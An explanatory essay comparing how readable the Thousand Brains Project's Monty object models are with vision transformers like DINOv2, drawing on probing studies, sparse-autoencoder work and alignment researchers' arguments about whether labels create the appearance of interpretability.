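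Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, measured how readable the items are in vision networks. They cut each image into 16 squares and had one AI model describe each square in words. A language model used the descriptions and one item's activity to propose a name for the item, then used that name to predict the item's activity on new images. If "handle" is a good name for an item, it should predict high activity on the square with our mug's handle. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, so a perfect score is 1.

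Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and image collection, the autoencoders accounted for between 89% and 99% of the variation in the activations, but the average readability scores ranged only from 0.02 to 0.43. Other common measures of interpretability mostly did not agree with this score or with each other. The descriptions may be part of the problem, since they leave out much of what is in a square. They do carry real information, because when the researchers shuffled them, the score for one combination fell from 0.35 to about zero. In a survey of 16 people, human scores rose and fell with the automatic ones, but the survey covered only two items, one for branches and one for water.

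### Objects, places and poses

A trained network might hold the kind of information that is in Monty's hypotheses, but without labels. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, looked for a basic ingredient of an object record, namely whether two patches belong to the same object. They trained a probe on pairs of patch activations x and y from photographs in which people had outlined the objects:

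p(same object) = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b)

The matrices W₁ and W₂ reduce each activation to a shorter list of numbers, and the probe compares the two lists. On a large version of DINOv2, the probe was right for 90.2% of pairs, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". It also did better than a probe that identified each patch's category separately and then compared categories, so the network represents more than the fact that both patches look like part of a mug.

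The result depended on the network's training and on the layer examined. A vision transformer trained on labelled photographs reached 84.2%, while one trained to fill in hidden parts of images reached only 76.3%. In a test picture with three red cars, two of them identical, the middle layers of DINOv2 kept the cars apart, while later layers increasingly grouped them together. So for our photograph, the middle layers are probably the best place to look for information about which of the two mugs a handle belongs to.

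Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the probe's accuracy varied widely with object size. When both patches came from the same object, the probe classified them correctly 97.5% of the time for objects covering two to four patches, but only 61.6% of the time for objects covering 64 or more. The main cause was the distance between patches. On one image collection, the average probability that the probe gave to "same object" for two patches of a single object fell from 0.69 when they were neighbours to 0.44 when they were more than 15 patches apart, so at that distance its average output favoured "different".

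Singal also found that the probe linked handles with their mugs as readily as it linked two patches of the same mug. But it was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, even at equal distances, so two red mugs on one desk are a hard case. The gap was only about half as large when patches were compared by the similarity of their activations alone, so resemblance between patches doesn't fully explain the confusion. These networks seem to have a tendency to group nearby, similar patches, which is much less than a record of each object.

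The richest evidence on position and depth comes from the dictionary of 32,000 items that Fel and colleagues trained on DINOv2. Three items were active across the whole image collection and encoded whether a patch was at the left, right or bottom of the picture. The 50 items that mattered most for outlining objects all followed object borders. To study depth, the researchers altered images to remove particular clues, such as by blurring away shadows, and checked which of the most depth-related items responded. These items fell into three families, which tracked converging lines, shadows and changes in fine texture. People use the same clues to judge depth in a flat picture, and DINOv2 had learned them without any depth measurements.

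Some of the most important concepts for recognising an object are active everywhere except on the object, yet become inactive when the object is removed from the picture. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. In a picture of a mug on a desk, an "Elsewhere" concept for the mug would be active on the desk but not on the mug. Anyone who saw only where the concept was active would wrongly conclude that the network recognised the mug by the desk. Covering parts of the picture would show that the concept depends on the mug, because it becomes inactive when the mug is covered. Fel and colleagues interpret these concepts as a learned form of "not here, but somewhere". There may be a simpler explanation, since attention could just copy information about the mug to the patches around it.

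In these readings, "left" means the left of the picture, and shadows are clues to distance from the camera. None of the readings is relative to the mug, so none is a pose in Monty's sense. A network might also encode locations on the mug, but the binding and dictionary studies didn't test for this. The vision transformer that Leadholm and colleagues tested did badly on orientation. This shows that orientation was hard to learn from its activations, but they may still have encoded it.

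### From decoding to use

A successful probe shows that information is available in the activations. It doesn't show that the network does anything with it. Suppose that a probe reads the side of the handle along a direction w of length 1, and that the network computes its scores from the same activations as Uh, where U is a matrix of weights. Removing everything the probe reads gives

h′ = h − (w·h)w

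and the new scores are

Uh′ = Uh − (w·h)Uw

If Uw is zero, the scores don't change at all. The probe could be right every time about which side the handle is on while the network made no use of that information. This is easy to imagine in practice, because a photograph contains many facts that aren't needed to name a mug, and many of them are still present after several layers.

DINOv2 has no depth output of its own, so researchers trained a simple extra layer to estimate depth from its activations. Fel and colleagues could then calculate exactly how much each dictionary item contributed to that layer. Their ranking of these items shows what the added layer uses, but it doesn't show what DINOv2 itself does with shadows and converging lines.

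Li and colleagues went further with object binding, using their probe to split each patch's activation into a binding part and a remainder. They then shuffled the binding parts between patches at layer 18, so the handle's patch might carry the binding part from a patch of the desk. After retraining the layers that draw outlines, they measured how well the predicted regions overlapped the true ones. The overlap fell from 44.1% to 39.2% for regions by category and from 35.1% to 28.2% for individual objects. The drop was proportionally larger for individual objects, as expected if the binding part keeps objects separate. The network's loss on its original training task also rose, from 0.618 to 0.675.

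They also tried the opposite change, replacing each patch's binding part with the average for its true object. This raised the overlap for individual objects from 35.1% to 37.0%. An improvement is harder to attribute to damage than a decline is. The overlap for categories fell slightly.

This is decent evidence that the information matters, but Li and colleagues say they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance on such tasks. Their split between binding and everything else is an assumption, so the shuffle may have moved other useful information too. Shuffling an equally large, randomly chosen part of the activations would help to settle this. If that did as much harm, the effect of the original shuffle would not be specific to binding.

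Even a careful reading of one layer can miss what happens in later layers. Karl Li's removal experiments include a pair of features that contributed nearly the same thing at the layer where he removed them, but removing one changed the final output quite differently from removing the other. This mismatch persisted on a fresh set of images. Such cases were rare, and comparing features at the edited layer correctly predicted the outcome for about 99% of pairs. Researchers could therefore use this less demanding comparison to screen most features and save the full test for those that matter.

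### What "opaque" means

Lang (2026), in *A Beautiful Puzzle*, quotes Fel as disliking the term "black box" and preferring "glass box", because researchers can see every weight and number in a network but don't yet know what they mean. On this view, a network's opacity is how much work it takes to read and how unsure the reader is afterwards, neither of which is a fixed property of the network.

Reading a vision model still takes considerable work. Fel told Lang that his group spent three months inspecting the concepts in one model. He sometimes thinks researchers have to start again with every new model, but when he is more optimistic he expects much of what they learn to carry over. Some steps now take less computation. In tests by Chiaburu and colleagues, a language model with 4 billion parameters named dictionary items about as well as one with 26 billion.

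The uncertainty has become easier to measure, but it is still not small. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues warned against judging a saliency map by whether it looked right. By 2026, researchers could measure how often a network feature would do the same thing in a retrained dictionary, and at layer 6 of DINOv2 the rate was 12%.

Monty still has a large advantage on questions that its designers anticipated. Its log shows whether it has placed two observations on the same mug, and anyone can check in the code how that entry was produced. Answering the equivalent question for DINOv2 takes thousands of outlined objects, a trained probe and an intervention, and the answer becomes less reliable as the mug fills more of the picture. Monty's log has no entry for questions that nobody anticipated, such as what a system has learned about shadows, but researchers may be able to answer them for DINOv2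 using a dictionary.

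## Whether the readability comes from the labels

One of Monty's hypotheses might be written as "mug, right way up, sensor near the top of the handle, 11.2", but most of that wording comes from people. Monty stores something closer to "new_object_0; rotation 0, 0, 0; location 5, 0, 8; evidence 11.2". Someone plotted the location, saw that it was on the handle, and decided that new_object_0 was a mug. If Monty seems clear mainly because of these labels, its transparency advantage over a vision transformer is smaller than it looks, since people can label the parts of a network too.

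### The sprinkler without its name

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth made this objection to structured models in general. Wentworth starts from a causal diagram in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects how often it rains and how often people run the sprinkler. Rain and the sprinkler can each make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The diagram has a node for each of these five things and an arrow for each influence, and it looks very easy to interpret.

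Wentworth thinks the diagram looks readable because its nodes have names. The mathematics doesn't use the names, and neither would a program that ran on the diagram. The same five nodes and arrows could describe someone's sleep: the season affects the room's temperature and how much the person exercises, both of these affect how well they sleep, and their sleep affects how productive they are the next day. Replacing the names with random strings would make the diagram look much more obscure without changing its content.

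Wentworth accepts that causal diagrams were never meant to connect symbols to real sprinklers, but says that making this connection is "exactly what interpretability is all about". When researchers find a unit in a network that reliably becomes active for trees, they have learned what the unit corresponds to in the world. To do the same for a structured model, they would have to remove the names and work out from scratch what each node stands for. Wentworth concludes that nobody is better at this for logic or probability than for deep learning. Deep networks may be safer in one respect, because their units have no names and people can easily see that they don't know what the units stand for.

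He calls the names "suggestively-named LISP tokens", after the programming language that many early AI researchers used. The worry goes back at least to 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott published "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". McDermott mocked programmers who called a routine UNDERSTAND and then assumed it understood something. He suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that.

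Wentworth is right that the names don't affect the calculation, but his account of interpretability covers only what a system represents. People also want to know how those representations lead to the system's output, and someone with the nameless sprinkler diagram can still answer questions about that. For example, they can see that the season's node affects the slipperiness node only through the wetness node, so once the wetness is known, the season makes no further difference. This is true whatever the diagram is about. Finding the equivalent fact in a deep network's weights would take a research project.

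### Five parameters or a trillion

In a review posted under Wentworth's essay, Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, called the main point true and important but the title too strong. If a probabilistic program needs 5 unlabelled parameters to solve a problem and a deep network needs 5,000, the program is obviously easier to interpret. If the program needs a trillion and the network a quadrillion, nobody can interpret either one, and calling the program more interpretable gives the wrong impression, even though it may be literally true. Byrnes would have preferred a title like "structured systems can be giant inscrutable messes too".

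Another commenter doubted that M would often be much smaller than N, arguing that probabilistic programs flexible enough to grow with their data would generally need about as many parameters as deep networks. The commenter allowed exceptions for processes people already understand well, as in some physics experiments, and for data so noisy that a simple model captures everything there is to learn.

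Monty is more like the physics experiment, because its designers built in the knowledge that objects are rigid things in three-dimensional space. If Monty stored 2,000 points for each of the 77 household objects, with 15 numbers per point, its models would contain about 2.3 million numbers in total. That is fewer than the about 86 million in a standard-size vision transformer, but still far too many for anyone to read through.

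Counting parameters can't answer Wentworth's question, though, because the count indicates how hard a calculation would be to follow, not how hard it would be to tell what the calculation is about. The sprinkler diagram needs only 11 probabilities if each variable has two possible values, but nobody could guess from those numbers that it was about a sidewalk. A stored mug would have 30,000 numbers, and people might recognise it immediately from a plot.

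### Byrnes's question and Ruthenis's hope

In August 2025, Byrnes asked whether inscrutability had always been inevitable. He gave the example that tyres are usually black. Nobody building a capable AI would type in every such fact. They would write an algorithm to learn them. That algorithm might be short and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and people still couldn't read what the model had learned.

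Monty is a middle case between entering facts by hand and letting an algorithm store them in any form that works. It learns where a mug's handle is, but its designers decided in advance that it would store such knowledge as points in space. So a learning algorithm can store what it learns in a known format. But Byrnes asked about systems with general knowledge of the world, and a format that suits the shape of a mug may not suit the fact that tyres are usually black.

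In *Research Agenda*, Thane Ruthenis (2025) is more hopeful about general knowledge. He wants to find a process that produces a world model (a structured description of how the world works) in a symbolic language that people can learn to read. By readable he means that interpreting the model would be like understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook, which is a lot of work but doesn't require a philosophical breakthrough.

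Ruthenis's argument depends on compression. People understand complicated things in layers, for example a body as organs, organs as tissues and tissues as cells, and each step is simple given the ones before it. He thinks this works because the world is organised that way. If so, the shortest complete description of a large dataset would have the same layers, since it would state whatever the parts have in common once, at the level above them. He would measure length in a language people already know, such as Python. If another language suited the world better, the compressor would first have to define it in Python, as briefly as possible, and a reader could follow the definitions. A neural network would make the description long, because every weight would have to be listed separately.

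One objection to this is that advanced world models are bound to be messy. Ruthenis replies that people can read their own world models. A second objection is that symbolic methods have a poor record. He replies that earlier systems failed because they tried to learn by searching through symbolic structures, which is hard. He proposes only that the result should be symbolic, whatever process produces it. Much of the plan is still missing. He describes one of its three main problems, dividing raw data into comparable samples, as basically untouched.

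The reply about human minds is weak. A person who thinks about trees has seen trees, so they already have the connection Wentworth asks about. Someone else reading a written copy of that person's world model would have to make the connection again. Ruthenis also concedes in a footnote that parts of human world models may be accessible only to intuition.

Ruthenis's definitions have a similar gap. Tracing a term back to Python would show how it relates to other terms and to operations on data, but Python has no word for bark or leaves. A reader would have to recognise trees from the structure alone, which is impossible with five nodes and a few arrows because too many things fit them. A structure with millions of interlocking parts might fit only one thing, and Ruthenis is in effect assuming that it would. Monty's object models offer a small test of that assumption.

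### Deleting the word "mug"

The Thousand Brains Project has already run something like this test, though for another purpose. In its tutorial *Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Monty learns a mug and a bowl without being given their names and stores them as new_object_0 and new_object_1. The tutorial then plots the bowl's model after each of three encounters. The first version is somewhat incomplete, and the later ones are more complete.

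The demonstration isn't blind, because the plot is titled "Bowl Object Models" and a code comment explains which model belongs to the bowl. In a fair test, people who had never seen the collection would try to name all 77 household objects from untitled plots. They would probably do well with the mug and the fork, but poorly with the cracker box and the sugar box, which would both look like a box.

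The mug should do well because its shape doesn't depend on any names, or even on how the axes lie. Suppose someone rotates the model's axes by A and shifts the zero point by t, so that each stored location x becomes Ax + t. The distance between any two points stays the same:

‖(Axᵢ + t) − (Axⱼ + t)‖ = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

With 2,000 points, there are almost two million distances between pairs of points, and very few everyday objects would fit them all. People are also good at recognising shapes by eye, which they can't do with a table of probabilities. The distances leave only a few things open. Without a unit of length, they can't distinguish a toy car from a full-sized one, and even with one, they can't distinguish a left shoe from a right shoe.

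Wentworth would want to remove more than the word "mug". Every number in a stored point, including the colour values, also has a name in Monty's code, and perhaps people can plot the points only because someone marked three of the numbers as a location. Suppose someone deletes these names too and prints a log with unlabelled columns, where each row shows one hypothesis at one step. As the sensor moves over the mug, only four columns change, because the object and the orientation stay the same during an attempt. If the sensor moves 3 centimetres, the changes in three of those columns combine to a distance of 3 centimetres for every hypothesis, because rotating a movement doesn't alter its length. Those three columns must be the location, and the fourth is the evidence value.

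So a person can recover the meaning of the coordinates by moving the sensor and measuring. Wentworth asks for this kind of connection to the world, which the sprinkler diagram lacks. The connection comes more from the sensor module and the camera's known pose than from the explicit format of the models. If someone fed the learning module three share prices instead of three distances, the arithmetic would still run, but the stored points would have nothing to do with space. A sprinkler model connected to a rain gauge and a moisture sensor would pass a test much like Monty's.

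A vision transformer's inputs are connected to the world too, so anyone could work out which one is the top left pixel by covering that corner of the camera. But each layer mixes its inputs into new quantities, so knowing what the pixels mean doesn't reveal what a number in layer 6 means. Monty stores the same quantities that its sensor module sends, so someone who has identified the coordinates in the module's message has also identified them in the memory.

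### Two cans, half a mug and a concept

Suppose Monty has stored a can of tomato soup and a can of mushroom soup. They have the same size and shape, and both labels are red all over apart from the lettering. Monty doesn't store words, only the colour at the centre of each patch, so the two plots look alike without their names. The names are misleading because someone who saw them in a list of Monty's objects would assume that it could tell the cans apart, while seeing the plots would make them suspect that it couldn't. Wentworth's warning about decorative names applies to this example.

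An incomplete model can cause the same trouble. If the sensor has scanned only the side of a mug opposite the handle, the plot shows part of a cylinder, which could belong to a tumbler, a can or a vase. A reader who sees the title "mug" may not notice that the handle is missing, because they already know what mugs look like. It would therefore make sense for developers to look at each plot without its name and write down what they think it shows before checking.

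A model may still work even if people can't identify it. Monty recognised about half of the household objects using models built from a single training view, yet people probably couldn't name many of those models from a plot. People can also identify a model that is inaccurate, since they could easily name a mug's model from its outline even if every colour in it were wrong.

Models of abstract concepts would be harder to read without labels. The project's researchers think that reference frames could eventually hold things other than physical objects. A model of how an office approves spending, for example, might have one point for the request, one for the manager's review and one for the signature, with each movement between points being a step in the procedure. Without names, the model is three points in a row that could equally describe a visit to the dentist, and there is no physical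 object to measure it against. Wentworth's argument therefore applies in full, as it does to the sprinkler diagram.

An abstract representation can still be readable without labels. If a model stored a melody as pitch against time, a musician could probably recognise the tune from an unlabelled plot, because pitch and time can both be measured and a few dozen notes in order fit very few tunes. The office procedure can't be recognised this way because its axes don't correspond to measurable quantities and its structure is so sparse that it fits almost anything.

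### Who does the sorting

In supervised training, researchers give Monty each object's name and orientation. If they always typed "x7" instead of "mug", Monty would store the same points and recognise the same objects.

It does matter that the researchers give an object the same label each time, because the label determines which model Monty adds new points to. The orientation they supply lines the new points up with the old ones. If the researchers assigned "mug" and "bowl" at random, both models would be a jumble of the two objects. So Wentworth's claim that the calculation ignores the names holds for a finished model but not for this kind of training. A plot of a mug can be readable without its title partly because people had already sorted the observations by object.

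In unsupervised learning, Monty has to sort its observations by object itself. In the Thousand Brains Project's tutorial, Monty encounters the mug and the bowl three times each, in a new random orientation every time. At the first encounter with each object, it finds no match in memory and stores a new model. At later encounters, once it finds a match, it explores the object for another 1,000 steps and adds the new observations to the stored model. Between encounters, the software resets the evidence values to zero, which is the only signal to Monty that the object may have changed.

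Monty sorted all four later encounters correctly, but the task was easy because the two objects had quite different shapes and Monty met them one at a time. The designers had also set the thresholds carefully. Monty had to take at least 100 steps before recognising anything, and the leading object needed an evidence value of at least 100, because with only two objects in memory Monty might otherwise settle on the wrong one too early. The designers also raised the amount of evidence Monty needs before treating orientations as symmetric, which they call a temporary fix.

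Errors in orientation can also corrupt the stored model, because Monty uses the pose it has worked out to place new observations. If it recognises the mug but gets the orientation wrong by 180 degrees, it will add the handle on the wrong side, and the stored mug will have two handles. Each such error makes the model harder for a person to name, and probably harder for Monty to match. Supervised training avoids the problem, so plots from supervised experiments may look tidier than anything Monty would produce on its own.

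### One model, several objects

An unsupervised system can also divide the world into objects differently than people do. It may merge several objects into one model, or keep several models of a single object. To detect this, the Thousand Brains Project's software records which real objects contributed to each model and which models each real object contributed to. In the forum thread *Some Questions from the Documentation*, Viviane Clay explains that the learning module never uses these records, which are there so experimenters can see what it has merged or duplicated.

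Here is an invented example with three objects and four models:

| Model | Real objects that contributed |
|---|---|
| new_object_0 | Mug, soup can |
| new_object_1 | Bowl |
| new_object_2 | Mug |
| new_object_3 | Mug |

The project summarises the lists in two averages. The mean number of objects per model is (2 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.25. The mug contributed to three models and the others to one each, so the mean number of models per object is (3 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 1.67. Clay says both averages would be 1 in a perfect world. The project reports both for its benchmark experiments, and Clay also points to recorded examples in which Monty merged several objects.

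The average number of objects per model can be close to 1 even when one of the models is bad. If nine models out of ten come from one object each and the tenth comes from two, the mean is 1.1. It is also 1.1 if 99 models out of 100 come from one object each and the last comes from 11. The model that comes from two objects is only slightly mixed, but a person probably couldn't interpret the one that comes from 11. Someone who wants to know whether the models are readable therefore needs the number of objects for each model.

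The software also uses its record of each model's source objects to score Monty's matches. If a match counts as correct whenever the object is among the model's sources, a system that merged every object into one model would be correct every time. A high score in unsupervised learning therefore means little without the number of objects per model.

Merging can be useful. Clay gives the example of hot air balloons, where one general model may be better than a separate model of every balloon. In *Learning Categories of Objects*, a forum member replying to YiannosD suggests that the threshold for treating an object as unfamiliar could control how general the models are. One learning module might separate conifers from deciduous trees, while another with a stricter threshold separated the species. This is only a proposal. If it worked, the word that fitted a model would depend on the threshold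 somebody had chosen, and some thresholds would produce groups that have no English name, such as mugs together with small pitchers but not large ones.

The matching distance can be hard to set. In *Monty on the MNIST dataset*, a user reports that Monty put a handwritten 0 and a handwritten 1 into the same model, new_object0. When the user made the distance extremely small, Monty created several new models for the same image, and the user couldn't find a good value in between. This was a modified, two-dimensional version of Monty, and Clay warned that the type of model it used had seen little testing and probably still had bugs, so this result is not a fair measure of how often the standard version merges objects.

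### A plot of a 2

The same thread has a better example of what a readable plot leaves out. The user trained Monty on one labelled, handwritten 2 and tested it on ten 2s, including the training image. Monty recognised five. Clay ran a modified version of the user's code and found that a 1 could also match the wrong digit. Monty had learned the 1 as a single stroke, and a 1 written in another style fitted the stored 2 better than the stored 1.

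Presumably anyone who saw a plot of the stored 2 would recognize it as a 2 even without its name, so the plot passes the label-removal test. But the plot doesn't show which digits Monty matched to this model. Monty failed to match half of the user's 2s to it, and in Clay's version matched at least one 1 to it. Wentworth asks whether a node labeled "tree" robustly represents trees, and these errors suggest that the stored 2 does not robustly represent 2s.

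Clay could see what had gone wrong by plotting the observations over both stored models, which works because the models are made of points in space. This is useful for diagnosis, but the system had to misread the 1 first. The plot of the 2 alone would have given her no reason to expect trouble with that way of writing a 1.

She suggested training Monty on several versions of each digit, with labels such as 1_1 and 1_2, and accepting either as a correct 1 by comparing only the part of the label before the underscore. This is a sensible fix, but Monty would then have unrelated models for 1_1 and 1_2, and only the labels and the scoring code would record that both are 1s. If someone deleted the labels, nobody could recover that fact by inspecting the stored points.

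Naming a model that Monty learned without supervision is much like naming an item in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, but researchers have two advantages with Monty. They can plot the model, and in an experiment they have an exact list of the objects that went into it, whereas they usually name a dictionary item from a sample of the images that activate it most. However, the list exists only because the simulator tracks which object it is presenting. A robot that learned by exploring a kitchen would have a model called new_object_7 and no record of which objects went into it.

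The premise that people can read Monty's stored knowledge therefore holds for the shape and size of a rigid object that the sensor has explored thoroughly. Anyone who can move the sensor and measure the result can recover what the coordinates mean, so Wentworth's conclusion that structure gives no head start is wrong for such objects. The premise is much weaker as a claim about which things Monty will match to the model. To find that out, a developer has to present many objects, including some that only resemble a mug, and record which ones Monty identifies as new_object_0. A researcher would have to test a deep network's "coffee mug" output in the same way.

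## How far readability survives learned parts, composition and scale

Monty is readable partly because it doesn't do much yet. It computes its sensed features with fixed formulas, one learning module can recognise an object by itself, and in the main experiments it had models of only 77 objects. Its designers plan to change all three, and each change would make some of its records harder to read.

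### Learned parts behind a fixed format

Monty's sensor module uses geometry to calculate the direction and curvature of a surface from depth readings. Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins expect future versions to learn some sensed features instead, and write in *The Thousand Brains Project* that Monty's components may give way to "more powerful, albeit more inscrutable neural components". Such swaps are easy because modules communicate only through messages in a fixed format. A neural network that outputs a location, an orientation and some sensed features could replace the current sensor module without changes to the learning modules.

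Suppose a small network turns each patch into 64 numbers that describe its texture, while geometry still supplies the location and orientation. A plot of the stored mug would still look like a mug, and a developer could still split the mug's lead over the soup can into contributions. They might find that 0.8 points came from a texture match on the handle. But they couldn't tell which aspect of the texture had matched, whereas with color they can see that red matched red. To find out, they would need the tools used to interpret deep networks. This would take less work than interpreting a vision transformer, because the network's input is a single patch and the developer could compare all the patches that produced similar numbers.

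A network could also estimate the location and orientation, for example from a camera that doesn't measure depth. Anyone could still check these estimates with a ruler and a protractor, and they would stay accurate if the network were trained to match measured values. Training that rewarded only correct object names would not ensure this. If the network made every distance 10% too long, Monty would also store every model 10% too large, and recognition would be about as good as before. The error would not be visible in the plots, so someone would have to measure with a ruler to find it.

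Most would be lost if the learning module itself became a neural network.

| Part that becomes a neural network | What a person can still read directly | What needs other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Texture and similar sensed features | Shapes of stored models, hypotheses, the size of each contribution | What a matching texture code means |
| Location and orientation of each patch | The same, if training ties them to real measurements | Why an estimate is wrong |
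| Learning module | The object and pose it reports, its votes, its goal states | What it has stored, and why it prefers one answer |

If Monty used a network as its learning module, its messages would still include a pose and a proposed movement, which a classifier's label does not. But the votes might not reflect how the module reached its answer, because the network could compute the two differently. Researchers would have to test for this, as they did with attention in language networks.

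### A logo on a mug

Many objects have parts that are objects themselves. A logo on a mug may also appear on a hat, and people who know the logo don't have to relearn it for each. In *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (2025, revised August 2026), Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay propose how the cortex reuses learned objects in this way, and they expect the ideas to be critical for future versions of systems like Monty.

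In their proposal, two cortical columns receive input from the same spot. The lower one recognises the logo and the higher one recognises the mug. The lower column sends up only the logo's identity, not the rest of its model of the logo, and the higher column stores that identity as a feature at the current location on the mug. The higher column sends down a prediction of which object the lower column is sensing and where on that object. The exchange is lopsided because the lower column can't determine from the logo whether it is on a mug or a hat, while the higher column can predict the logo once it has recognised the mug.

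If Monty worked this way, a point in the higher module's model of the mug might list "new_object_7" as a sensed feature. A person would have to open the lower module's memory and plot new_object_7 to find out what that means. The entry is only a pointer, so its meaning can change while the mug's model stays the same. For example, if the lower module later merged two logos into new_object_7, the entry would then mean "one of two logos".

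Hawkins and colleagues first assumed that a single location, orientation and scale would be enough to place a logo on a mug. They abandoned this because people quickly learn logos that bend in the middle or get larger towards one end. They now propose that the brain learns the relationship separately at each location. That would make the record of the logo's placement more flexible but harder to read. A single placement takes seven numbers (three for location, three for orientation and one for scale), from which a person could read "upright, halfway up, half size". If the logo covered 200 stored points, each with its own seven numbers, the record would contain 1,400 numbers. A person would need a plot to see that the logo was upright, though the plot would also show a bend that seven numbers can't describe.

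The proposal has no fixed order of parts and wholes either. A mug can have a logo, and the logo can contain a picture of a mug. Two levels of columns can handle deeper structures by shifting attention. The higher column may represent a dog while the lower one represents its head, and then the higher one represents the head while the lower one represents an eye. A log of the higher module would therefore show the dog at one step and the head at the next. In the forum discussion of the Thousand Brains Project's *Hierarchy or Heterarchy?* (2025), a reply says that the brain would learn the same object at several levels and at different resolutions. The lowest level could have a model of a stapler without parts. A developer checking what such a system had stored about staplers would have several models to read.

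### A wrong answer that crosses two modules

Suppose a system of this kind has stored models of a café mug and a bakery mug, which have the same shape but slightly different logos. The object on the table is the café mug. The numbers in this example are invented, and so is the rule for adding expectations to evidence, which the theory doesn't specify.

Before the sensor reaches the logo, the bakery mug leads slightly in the higher module, by 6.0 to 5.9. The higher module therefore sends the lower module a prediction of the bakery logo, which adds 0.5 to that logo's score. The lower module's own observations put the café logo ahead by 3.2 to 3.0, but with the added 0.5 the bakery logo wins by 3.5 to 3.2. The lower module sends "bakery logo" up to the higher module, which adds a point to the bakery mug for the match. The bakery mug now leads by 7.0 to 5.9.

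A developer who read only the higher module's log would conclude that the system chose the bakery mug because it found the bakery logo. That correctly describes the higher module's arithmetic but doesn't explain why the bakery logo won. The lower module's log would show why, if it recorded observations and expectations separately. The expectation that favored the bakery logo came from the higher module one step earlier, when the bakery mug was ahead by a tenth of a point. To confirm the diagnosis, the developer could turn off the expectation and rerun the attempt. The lower module would then send "café logo", and the café mug would lead by 6.9 to 6.0.

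Every number in this trail is readable, but following it requires checking two logs, going back to an earlier step and running the system again. Hawkins and colleagues argue that expectations like this make perception faster and more robust, and a correct guess about the mug would usually help the lower module read a blurred logo.

It is also harder to trace exactly how each observation affects the final score when one module feeds another than within a single module. The lower module sends up only its winner, so a result of 3.5 to 3.2 has the same effect on the higher module as 35 to 3. A small change in one observation of the logo could leave the mug's score unchanged or alter it by a whole point. Monty's message format has room for a confidence value, which would at least let a reader see how close the lower module's result was.

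Voting adds more routes for evidence. In the experiments by Leadholm and colleagues, every learning module could send votes to every other, so a system with eight modules had 56 one-way connections, each of which could carry evidence at every step. If the system also used composition, the log would have to record the source of every contribution, and a developer would need software to search it.

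### How many hypotheses there are

Scale can make records hard to read even in a single module with fixed formulas. The number of hypotheses at the start of a recognition attempt is roughly:

hypotheses = objects × stored points per object × orientations per point

With 77 objects, two orientations per point and an assumed 2,000 points per object, this comes to 308,000 hypotheses. If the first patch is flat, and assuming Monty then samples eight rotations per point, the total is about 1.2 million. Leadholm and colleagues mention "thousands of hypotheses", so these estimates may be too high, or the phrase may cover only the hypotheses that Monty is still updating. Reading 308,000 hypotheses at one per second would take a person about three and a half days.

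A developer would sort the list by score and read the first entries, but these can be repetitive. If the sensor is near the top of the mug's handle, hypotheses that place it a few millimetres to either side will score almost as well, so the first fifty entries may be versions of one guess. Software can group them by object and orientation, but if the memory contained a thousand mugs, nearly all the highest-scoring groups would be mugs, and the developer would have to compare handles to understand why one scored highest.

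Leadholm and colleagues report that Monty had about 4 million parameters after learning all 77 objects, compared with about 86 million for the vision transformer they tested. But Monty's total depends on the number of objects, at about 52,000 parameters per object. If memory kept growing at that rate, Monty would match the transformer at around 1,650 objects and need about 1.1 billion parameters for 21,000 objects, roughly the number of categories in the transformer's pretraining images. Even that comparison favors Monty, because each of its models describes one particular object, such as a single mug, while a category covers mugs in general. Adding a category to the transformer enlarges only its last layer, by 769 parameters in the standard configuration, although the network still has to be trained to use it.

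Growth harms Monty's readability less than these totals suggest. Each of the 1.1 billion numbers would still have a known meaning, and learning a new object wouldn't change the old models. Leadholm and colleagues taught Monty the 77 objects one at a time and measured its accuracy on all the objects learned so far. Accuracy fell only slightly, because of interference between similar objects. The transformer, which changes all its weights whenever it learns, largely forgot the earlier objects. This is an unusually hard test for a deep network, which normally trains on all its categories mixed together. Still, a developer who had checked Monty's model of the mug after ten objects wouldn't have to check it again after 77, whereas a probe fitted to the transformer might stop working after the next round of training.

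Each new object changes which objects the mug might be confused with. There are 2,926 pairs among 77 objects and 499,500 among 1,000. Nobody could compare that many plots by eye. A program could compare the models by calculating how far the points of one lie from those of another, much as Monty does when it chooses a goal state. The developer would then need to look only at the closest pairs.

### The price of making it cheaper

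Leadholm and colleagues say that the computation Monty needs for recognition grows in proportion to the number of objects it knows. With 77 objects, Monty was still more accurate than the transformers for a given amount of computation. Training Monty took roughly 528 million times fewer operations than training the pretrained transformer, counting the pretraining but not the computation needed to run the simulator. Training with so little computation also helps with diagnosis, because a developer can readily delete a mug's handle, retrain and see what changes.

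To slow the growth in the computation needed for recognition, Leadholm and colleagues suggest learning rules that merge models over time and break objects down into shared parts. With shared parts, Monty would store a logo once instead of once for every mug that had it. These changes would make Monty somewhat less readable. A merged model may not match any everyday word, and a model made of shared parts leads to the kind of trail in the café example. Monty's plots are clear partly because it has few enough objects to store each one separately and whole.

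The evidence for Monty comes from tests on single, simulated objects whose names and orientations were supplied in training. Leadholm and colleagues say they have not addressed moving objects, objects made of other objects, or actions that change the world.

The Thousand Brains Project has continued development since then. Its *Make Dataset to Test Compositional Objects* describes plans for mugs and bowls with logos on them, and announces that a first dataset exists and a more complex one for whole scenes will follow. *Exploring Benchmarks for Hierarchical Learning and Compositional Object Models* (2025) discusses how to measure progress when nobody has labelled the parts. One option is prediction error, the difference between the next observation and what the system expected from its model. According to *Brainstorming How to Demonstrate Benefits of Compositional Models* (2026), the team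 was still debating in January 2026 whether to write a paper on these models or spend the time on Monty itself.

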